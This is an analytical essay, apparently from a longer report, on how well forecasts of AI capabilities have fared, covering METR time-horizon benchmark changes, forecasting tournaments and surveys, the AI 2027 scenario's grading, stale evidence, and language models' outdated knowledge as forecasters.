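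More long tasks make the interval narrower. Time Horizon 1.0, the earlier version, had 14 tasks of at least eight hours, and the upper end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. On the newer version, it was 2.3 times the estimate.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks. The shortage of long tasks described here therefore applies to Time Horizon 1.1.

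Adding longer tasks doesn't automatically extend the old scale. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty for AI may not keep rising with the time tasks take humans. It could level off again, as it does for tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes.

### Joining an old test to a new one

When a test changes, a forecaster who wants to track a long trend has to put old and new results on one scale. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes how educational testers do this with anchors, which are either questions that appear in both versions or people who take both. For AI tests, models that take both versions can serve as the anchors.

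METR's move from Time Horizon 1.0 to 1.1 left less basis for comparing the two versions than one might expect. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, so only 102 of the original 170 tasks carried over unchanged. It re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, because some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the harness, and some had never been near the frontier. METR also replaced the software that runs the tests, which had a fairly small effect overall, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software.

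The results show what happens when someone joins the two versions without converting them. METR's figures for one version of GPT-4 and for Claude Opus 4.5 give three different growth rates:

| Source of the two horizons | GPT-4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the old version | 8.5 minutes | 289 minutes | 34-fold |
| Both from the new version | 3.6 minutes | 320 minutes | 89-fold |
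| GPT-4 from the old, Opus 4.5 from the new | 8.5 minutes | 320 minutes | 38-fold |

To convert between the versions, Costa used seven models with horizons on both and fitted

$$\log_2 H_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 H_{\text{old}} + \varepsilon$$

where $H$ is a model's horizon and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If $\beta$ is 1, the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor and the doubling time stays the same. Costa found a $\beta$ of 1.206, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.021 to 1.390. A doubling on the old version then corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one.

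Dividing an old doubling time by $\beta$ gives the new one. For models since 2023, this changes the doubling time from 165 days to 137, with a range of 119 to 162 days from the interval for $\beta$. METR measured 131 days on the new tasks. The two calculations share most of their data, so their agreement mainly confirms that the change of test can account for the faster trend.

If the same conversion held for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest, their horizons would be shorter, and the doubling time since 2019 would be shorter than METR's 196 days. But the seven models behind the conversion are all newer than these three, so applying it to them would be a large extrapolation.

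The result also depends on the scale. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with their scores on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was 0.976 in log-odds, which suggests a simple shift, but 1.312 in raw percentages. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and answer options and requires more reasoning, so even a slope of exactly 1 wouldn't prove that the tests measure the same thing.

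With so few models, a link can look sound because the data are too weak to reveal a problem. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. Costa's comparisons reach 80% power only if the true slope differs from 1 by at least about 0.25. At the slopes he observed, power was 63% for METR's two versions and 6% for the two MMLU tests.

A true slope of only 1.1 could still matter, because hundredfold growth on the old test would become 158-fold growth on the new one. Costa estimates that he would need 31 models for METR's versions and 23 for MMLU to detect such a slope with 80% power, assuming the same noise and spread of ability. He also treated the old scores as exact. Random errors in them usually lower the estimated slope, so the true slope between METR's versions may be somewhat higher than 1.206.

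Anchor benchmarks work only if their scores keep the same meaning as models change. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to check this for ten of them by comparing the scores of equally capable models released before and after each benchmark. Seven had no scores for earlier models, so they couldn't be checked. The other three, including METR's horizons, failed. Newer models may have seen the test in training, or they may really be better at what it measures, and the check can't distinguish between these explanations.

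### Which remedies would help

The evidence most directly supports testing the same models on both versions whenever a benchmark changes. Costa recommends retesting a fixed panel of open-weight models, which suit this well because a company can't withdraw copies already downloaded. The choice of models matters as much as the number, because doubling the spread of their abilities makes the slope as precise as quadrupling their number would. The panel would still need some closed models if the open-weight ones don't reach the top of the range.

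Independent repetition is the only way to find out how far the same error affects METR's results. A second team could catch mistakes in the harness or the scoring by rerunning METR's tasks. To check the choice of tasks, it would need to write new ones, time people on them and test many of the models METR has tested. Faulty test items would also be easier to spot if two separately built tests disagreed.

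The easiest improvement would be for closed developers to disclose their training compute. In Costa's sample, all 19 closed systems without a compute estimate already have a METR horizon, so disclosure would raise complete cases from 7 to 26 without any new tests. Testing the 35 open-weight systems on METR's tasks would add more cases, but it wouldn't show how much capability the closed developers get from their compute.

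## Surveys and tournaments scored against what happened

With so little public data, forecasters also rely on judgement, their own or other people's. Surveys and forecasting tournaments attach dates and probabilities to these judgements, so they can be scored later. In most of the contests scored so far, people underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise. Their record on other measures is mixed, and on some they expected too much.

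### Benchmark scores

In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a contest on Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate predictions. Participants forecast the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic and professional subjects.

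According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the best MATH score rose from about 7% to 50% in the contest's first year. The forecasters had predicted 13% for June 2022 and thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20%. The best MMLU score rose from 44% to 68%, compared with a forecast of 57%. Scores on a video-recognition benchmark also rose somewhat faster than the forecasters expected.

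The miss was partly bad luck, because the 50% result on MATH came out on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the miss would have been far smaller. Hypermind also limited how uncertain a forecast could be on some questions. However, a separate team of experienced forecasters, who worked without that limit, had given only about a 25% chance that MATH scores would pass 50% by 2026.

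The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions that have known answers. Four concern AI capabilities. Three are about benchmark scores, including QuALITY, a test of reading long texts, and the fourth is about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The table shows how much probability each group had given to what happened:

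| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

By the end of 2024, at least one group had become much better at forecasting benchmarks. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had found it through X or AI Digest's newsletter, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI later compared their forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

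| Question | Value given at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
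| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right overall, but it combined two groups whose medians were both wrong. OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a reported score of about 25%, while the survey was open. The median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered afterwards.

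The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks other models might have scored higher. It is further evidence that Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for this benchmark was too low.

Later forecasts by a broader group were again too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares some of the panel's forecasts with results up to October 2026. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, more than most panellists expected. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Some of the rise from 40% to 94% probably comes from Epoch AI's correction of the benchmark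 in June.

No such correction affects the comparison for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive-programming problems. Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, but models had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. In April, models also passed most panellists' year-end forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon.

### Where forecasters expected too much

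The Hypermind forecasters were somewhat too optimistic about the fourth benchmark, which measures robustness, or whether a model can still recognise images altered to fool it. They expected a score of about 70% by June 2022, but the best result was lower.

The clearest evidence of overestimates comes from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, which the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 of 111 questions with clear answers by June 2023. For each question, he calculated

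$$u = F(x)$$

where $x$ is the result and $F(x)$ is the probability the forecast had given to a result no higher than $x$. If $u$ is 0.9, the result was higher than the forecast thought 90% likely. Well-judged forecasts produce values of $u$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, while forecasts of too little progress produce mostly high ones.

Prieto found no sign of bias across all 69 questions combined, because errors in opposite directions roughly cancelled. When he separated the questions by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Their forecasts of economic indicators were also slightly high, but that could have been chance.

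Prieto doubts that all of these measures are very informative about AI. Some computing questions concerned the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers over six months depends partly on conference deadlines. Forecasts of spending on AI itself may be too low. Both groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence predicted in 2023 that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025.

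In AI Digest's survey, respondents overestimated public concern about technology and the score on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks explained the overestimate of the SWE-bench score, because estimates of the share of faulty tasks were only 5% to 10% and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found a larger share of faulty tasks, which makes them a more likely explanation.

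People sometimes underestimate AI's revenue and use as well as its benchmark scores. AI Digest's respondents expected about half the revenue that AI companies earned. The survey's starting value was partly out of date, but that explains only some of the error. Threefold growth, at the high end of what many respondents expected, would have raised revenue from the correct starting value of about $6.4 billion to $19.2 billion, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. Most LEAP panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. According to Todd, they were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP and employment.

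### How well the intervals fared

On average, AI Digest respondents' 80% intervals contained the result 77% of the time, which is close to the target. Their revenue forecasts were overconfident, though, with only 57.7% of intervals containing the result. Fewer than half of the respondents gave valid intervals, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The 77% figure also comes from only seven results. Everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same result, so a single surprise could have made hundreds of intervals miss at once.

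The Metaculus forecasts were more clearly overconfident when they were too high. If forecasts are well calibrated, only a fifth of the results below the median should also fall below the 10th percentile. Prieto found that more than half did. He also gave each forecast a logarithmic score, on which spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range earns zero. The average was 0.70, against 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus, and about 30% of the forecasts scored zero or less. Forecasts made further ahead of the answer were no less accurate.

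### Experts, superforecasters, the public and company leaders

Todd judges that company leaders predicted the progress of the previous 18 months most accurately, followed by AI experts, and that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. He suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have forecast well.

The evidence for that ranking is weaker for company leaders than for the other groups, because they rarely give probabilities and nobody chose in advance which of their statements to score. Their boldest predictions also can't be scored yet. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that company leaders expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. LEAP's experts expected it later and, in his account, gave a 23% chance that AI in 2030 would match a scenario of rapid progress. A commenter on the institute's post *Introducing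 LEAP* disputes that reading of the experts' answers, so the 23% should be treated with some caution.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts also disagreed widely among themselves. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between people, and the rest from each person's own uncertainty.

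In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts on average assigned about two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did to the AI results that occurred. Yet across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Members of the public scored only about as well as the bottom 3% of tournament participants.

Individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than two very simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly, which suits both methods, so assuming no change wouldn't necessarily work for AI benchmarks. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

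In AI Digest's survey, people who expected advanced AI soon were no better at forecasting benchmarks than those who expected it later. Those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did slightly worse, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### Unsolved mathematics

The largest apparent error concerns mathematics. Todd reports a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

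On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The work took 88 hours and thousands of AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). If the proof holds, it came about 28 years before the researchers' median date.

The proof still needs independent confirmation, which Todd thinks could take several years. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, says in Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* that AI has solved a Millennium Problem, but he works for OpenAI. How much of the approach was the model's own is also disputed. Hours before the announcement, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had released AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of copying their approach, and OpenAI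 denies having had access to their work.

OpenAI released solutions to many more problems on 6 October. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' first responses. Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable", and Roman Sauer recognised an unusual technique of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. The reactions show that specialists find the work impressive, but the site presents them as gut feelings, so they can't replace checking the proofs.

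Earlier results make it less likely that the surprise will disappear entirely. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May 2026. The mathematician Noga Alon called it arguably the best-known problem in discrete geometry. The conjecture is not a Millennium Problem, so disproving it wouldn't settle the survey's question if the Navier–Stokes proof failed.

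A median date also doesn't show how unlikely the researchers thought an early solution was. Suppose they had expected the same chance of success every year until someone found a solution. With a median 29 years away, the chance of success in the first 21 months would be

$$1 - 2^{-1.75/29} \approx 4\%$$

That would make the solution a serious surprise, though they hadn't ruled it out. Their real probability depends on the shape of the curve, which the survey didn't measure directly. In the earlier surveys of the series, each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) explains that the analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

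LEAP's experts look much better on nearly the same event. In 2025, they gave a median probability of 60% that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Problem by 2040. The top quarter gave 81% and the bottom quarter 30%. Counting help makes the condition easier to meet and the argument over credit less important. But neither 60% nor 81% by 2040 shows that a forecaster expected a solution in 2026. Todd, when asked about a deadline of December 2027, gave only a 7% chance.

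### AI 2027, a forecast that was too fast

AI 2027 is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario's numerical predictions in February 2026. They estimated a pace for each, where 1 means progress kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

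A rough version of the calculation divides the time an advance took in the scenario by the time it took in reality. In the scenario, the leading company's valuation reached $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI's valuation reached that level in October, six months after publication, so progress on this measure was about a third as fast as in the scenario.

Lifland and Kokotajlo grouped the predictions into categories and combined the results, which gave a pace between 58% and 66%. They chose 65% as their summary. Weighting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider that a worse measure. In July 2026, newer data raised their preliminary estimate to about 75%, and Todd cites a range of 70% to 90%.

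The starting values and reference curves also affected the grade. The scenario predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%, but the best score was 74.5%. The 72% may have been o3's announced score of 71.7%, which AI Digest refused to count because the model had five attempts at each task. If so, the scenario's starting value was too high. For time horizons, progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the group's forecasting model, but 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

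AI 2027 underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. In September 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $65 billion, compared with $38 billion for the largest company in the scenario.

AI 2027 described the course of events its authors thought most likely, and their median dates were later, so a pace below 1 doesn't show that their median forecasts were too fast. They also graded their own work, although they published a spreadsheet with every prediction and result. Even so, AI 2027 shows that people who take AI progress very seriously can overestimate it.

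### Are forecasters always too slow?

Some of the evidence for this view comes from scoring questions too early. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 events a 50% chance of happening within two years. Ten of them happen, five in the first year and five in the second, so her probabilities were right. But after one year, the only questions with answers are the five that resolved "yes", because none can resolve "no" until the deadline. Someone who scored her on those five would conclude that she was far too cautious.

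AI Digest's mid-2025 review shows the same effect. Only two questions had been answered by then, on whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity and for model autonomy, and both answers were "yes". Respondents had expected too much on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, but those questions couldn't be scored until the end of the year. Todd's comparison has the same problem, because it counts year-end forecasts that AI had already beaten by October. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but it couldn't be scored yet.

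Early scoring can't explain the misses on questions with a fixed date. Hypermind asked forecasters to predict the best MATH score on 30 June 2022, and the question would have been scored whether the result was high or low. The same is true of AI Digest's benchmark questions, where the forecasts were much more accurate.

The choice of questions also affects the results. People tend to ask about new, difficult benchmarks that are important to developers and that developers work hardest to improve on. AI Digest chose five benchmarks related to AI research to track a particular view of how AI would develop. The 2016 edition of the researcher survey covered a wider range of 32 milestones, from laundry folding to writing essays. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the 2016 forecasts "just right" overall. Planned Obsolescence also found them reasonably accurate, with language progressing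 faster than expected and games and robotics more slowly. The 2022 edition did worse, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 took only months to reach some milestones that researchers had expected to take years.

Many of the misses also share a cause. Better language models raised scores on both MATH and MMLU, and both benchmarks appeared in the Hypermind contest and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. On each of the tournament's four AI questions, experts gave the actual outcome 2.2 to 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters did. Only if the questions were independent can the four ratios be multiplied, which would favor the experts' forecasts by a factor of about 65. With a correlation of 0.5 between errors on different questions, the four results would provide only as much evidence as about 1.6 independent ones.

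The exceptions aren't independent either. AI Digest's respondents and AI 2027 both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, and the benchmark's faulty tasks may have caused both errors. The record therefore supports raising forecasts for popular benchmarks on which models still score poorly. It gives much less reason to raise them for benchmarks near their ceiling or for public opinion.

### What a fair score would need

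A fair comparison would fix the questions in advance and count all of them after their deadlines, including those about events that didn't happen. It would also score probabilities, for example with $\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If mathematicians accept the Navier–Stokes proof, a forecast of 81% by 2040 scores −0.21, one of 60% scores −0.51 and one of 30% scores −1.20. To reward accurate timing as well, the survey would have to ask for probabilities for several dates.

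The rules for deciding each answer also matter. In 2025, AI Digest expected to be unable to resolve its question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks because OpenAI had changed how it rates them. Epoch AI later counted the answer as "yes", which made the median forecast of 30% look too low. For FrontierMath, the survey's updated starting score of about 25% came from OpenAI's own test, but the final result came from Epoch AI, whose best score for o3 was 18.7%. Respondents who used OpenAI's figure as their baseline therefore started too high.

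Scoring should also test whether people's forecasts improve on a simple trend extrapolation, and should group questions that a single advance could decide. With few independent questions, even a good scoring rule can't reliably rank the forecasters.

Some forecasters improved after changing their methods. In 2021, Steinhardt expected even less progress on MATH than the Hypermind forecasters did. The next year, he combined past trends with a list of specific ways in which models might get better. His forecasts for mid-2023 were much closer. The actual results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU.

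Todd identifies two mistakes in his early forecasts. He often assumed a pace halfway between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one after it, but progress stayed on the faster one. He also compared gains in percentage points instead of on a logarithmic scale. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, but few of the later forecasts have been scored.

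The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that LEAP's experts and superforecasters had also raised their expectations when surveyed in April and May 2026. Raising a forecast after a surprise doesn't always improve it. Epoch AI's reviewer had expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of 2025 and considered 75% reasonable. The result was 40.7%, and he now thinks he reacted too strongly to o3.

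## Forecasts made from out-of-date evidence

Forecasters can underestimate AI because their evidence is old. When the LEAP panel forecast METR's time horizons in spring 2026, METR had already tested a model whose 80% horizon was about twice the longest published one. This lag also builds up before a test takes place and keeps growing after a survey closes.

### How evidence gets old

The delay between training and testing can be very short. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, had access to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, before the model's release. The delay is much longer when nobody has built the relevant test. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the first language model to beat the median expert on its virology test was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. SecureBio announced its results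 14 months later, in April 2025.

Testers also need time to check and publish their results. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its chart on 8 May, between five and ten weeks later. A survey that opens during such a gap relies on the previous record. Its organisers then need weeks to collect and analyse the answers. Their report stays online long afterwards, and readers may mistake its numbers for current ones.

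These delays add up. In a hypothetical example, a tester examines a model one month after its training ends and publishes the result two months later. A survey uses the result after another month, and its organisers report the answers two months after that. Someone who reads the report six months later is relying on evidence about a model that finished training 12 months earlier.

If a quantity doubles every $D$ months, a value that is $L$ months old understates the present one by a factor of

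$$2^{L/D}$$

| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |

METR estimates that the time horizon has doubled about every seven months over the long run, and about every four months for models since 2023. If a year-old table lists a horizon of 2 hours, the current horizon would be about 6.6 hours at the slower pace and 16 hours at the faster one.

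The formula gives the error of someone who mistakes the old value for the current one. A forecaster who knows how old the value is can multiply the value by the growth since then, which leaves only her uncertainty about the growth rate. If the doubling time could be anywhere from 4 to 7 months, her highest estimate of the current value is about 1.6 times her lowest when the old value is six months old, and about 2.4 times when it is a year old.

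The formula doesn't work for percentage scores, because a score of 60% can't double. For time horizons it gives only an average, because they rise in steps as new models appear. If nobody has built a better model in the past six months, a six-month-old value is still correct. Just after a big release, a value from the week before can be too low by a factor of two.

In some forecasts, the publication delay cancels out. Suppose METR always published its results two months after testing. Its April chart would show the best model from February, and its December chart would show the best model from October. The April chart would be a suitable baseline for predicting the December chart, because both are equally late, but it would be too low a baseline for predicting what the best system could do in December.

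### The LEAP forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its LEAP survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When it opened, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the survey asked how long it would be by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos. This was above the public's median and close to those of the experts and superforecasters, with almost eight months of the year left.

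The experts hadn't assumed especially slow growth. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in 255 days means doubling about every 216 days, which is close to METR's long-run trend. If the experts had expected the same growth rate but started from 3.1 hours on 8 May, their forecast for the end of the year would have been

$$3.1 \times 2^{237/216} \approx 6.6 \text{ hours}$$

or almost twice their actual median. For the year to end at 3.4 hours instead, growth would have to slow to one doubling in about five years.

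That correction may go too far. Anthropic's Mythos model was publicly known in April, and panellists who expected it to do well on METR's tasks may have already raised their forecasts. Adjusting their forecasts for the higher baseline would then count Mythos twice. The 3.1-hour figure is also a single measurement with its own error.

The delay in publishing the Mythos result explains only part of the jump from 1.5 to 3.1 hours. If the value doubles every four months, a delay of five to ten weeks makes the latest published value too low by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.5, but the new value was 2.1 times the old one. The rest could come from measurement error, an unusually large improvement, or the age of the model that held the previous record.

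Old evidence explains even less of the panel's longer forecasts. LEAP also asked when a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030, while the median dates were 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Even starting from 1.5 hours, a horizon that doubles every seven months reaches eight hours in September 2027. Starting from 3.1 hours moves that date only about seven months earlier, to February 2027. The experts' date therefore depends mainly on their expecting growth to slow, and a newer baseline would barely change it.

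### The virology forecast

An earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute produced forecasts of AI capabilities that were off by years. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic and when AI would reach capabilities that might raise that risk. TIME reports that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025.

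*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent expected AI to match the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test only after 2030. By April 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 could already do so.

The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as why an experiment failed. SecureBio gave virologists questions from their own areas of expertise, and they scored 22.1% on average. On the full test, o3 scored 43.8%, and it beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

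The respondents had little chance of knowing how good the models were. TIME reports that SecureBio was already testing AI systems on this task without the respondents' knowledge. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, available before the survey began, did better than about three quarters of the virologists. But matching the best team is harder than beating most individuals, and it isn't clear that any model before o3 could do it.

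Out-of-date beliefs about AI may not explain the whole error, because the respondents may also have overestimated the virologists. SecureBio itself was surprised that experts did so poorly on the test. Someone who expected the best team to score 80% could have chosen a date after 2030 even if they knew every current model well.

There is some evidence that specialists weren't following the models closely. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken its test whether they used language models in their work, and all said no. These virologists didn't make the forecasts, but many of the forecasters came from similar fields.

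The error matters because the experts' risk estimates depended on what AI could do. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best team on the virology test. Anyone who expected this only after 2030 would have given the higher figure little weight when estimating the risk for 2028. By the experts' own answers, learning that o3 had passed the threshold should have raised their estimates about fivefold. They may not have changed their estimates as they said they would, and TIME reports that the institute planned to survey them again to find out.

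### Language models as forecasters

Some forecasters now use language models to make or check their predictions. A model's training data end at a cutoff date, so without a search tool it may take an old AI system for the newest one. Asking the model for its cutoff is not a reliable way to correct for this. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the date the developer gives, the date the model gives and a date measured from what the model knows:

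| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023 and March 2024 |
| Grok 3 | November 2024 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Not given | October 2023 | July 2024 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025 version) | Not given | July 2024 | July 2024 |

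Where the table gives two measured dates, the test found two points at which the model's knowledge changed. DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025 with knowledge that ended around July 2024, about 13 months earlier. A time horizon that was current in July 2024 would have been too low at release by a factor of 3.6 if time horizons doubled every seven months, or 9.5 if they doubled every four. A user who believed the cutoff date the model gives for itself would think its knowledge was nine months older than it was, and would correct for too much growth.

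The developer's date isn't fully reliable either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may have information about events from a few months after its stated cutoff. This can spoil a backtest, because the model may already have the answers to questions it is supposed to forecast. The paper suggests using the model's release date as the latest possible cutoff, as long as the developer hasn't since added newer information to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. It also finds that cutoffs have been moving closer to release dates, so newer models are less out of date at release.

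Telling a model today's date helps less than one might hope. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured which year models treat as the present. They gave each model phrases such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb, such as "was", with that of a present or future one. They took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's current year. Across 13 models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, this year differed from the training cutoff by about ten months on average.

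The researchers then told instruction-tuned models that it was a different year. When asked directly, the models gave the new year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tenses matched it in only 1.7%. Verb tenses are weak evidence of how a model forecasts, and the researchers didn't test forecasting. But a model that correctly gives the year as 2026 may still treat 2024 as the present. It also learns nothing from the date about the AI systems released since its cutoff.

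Giving the model current information is a more direct remedy. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested this on general forecasting questions with models from that time. It used the Brier score, which is $(f-o)^2$ for a forecast probability $f$ and an outcome $o$ of 1 or 0, so lower is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.136 without extra information and 0.122 when given the current value of the quantity in question or, for questions from prediction markets, the crowd's current forecast. Superforecasters scored 0.096.

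All of the improvement came from the market questions, where the model's score fell from 0.133 to 0.107. On the other questions, where it received the current value of a statistic, its score was 0.138 either way. The overall score was slightly worse, at 0.127, with recent news articles added.

The gain on market questions is partly a result of the scoring. While a market question was still open, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts against the crowd's latest estimate, so a model could do well by staying close to the crowd forecast it had been given. The lack of improvement on the other questions may partly reflect the kind of questions they were. Many ask whether a number, such as a chess player's rating, will rise from its present level, and knowing that level may not help much. Knowing the present level should help more with a question such as whether METR's longest time horizon will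 pass eight hours. The comparison doesn't isolate questions about AI capabilities, so it can't show how much current information would help with them.

More recent AI forecasters rely heavily on search. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* describes the methods of the two best outside teams on ForecastBench. xAI let its Grok model search the web and the social network X, then averaged eight of its forecasts. The other team, Cassi, retrieved current material, filtered it for relevance and recency, and combined forecasts from several models. Both teams averaged multiple forecasts, which often improves accuracy on its own, so their results don't show how much search contributed.

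### Dating the evidence and updating the forecast

The simplest remedy for human forecasters is to write down when each piece of evidence was true. For a test result, this means recording the dates of the model's release, the test and the publication. SecureBio gives exact dates for its GPT-5.5 tests, which makes this easy, but many published scores have no test date.

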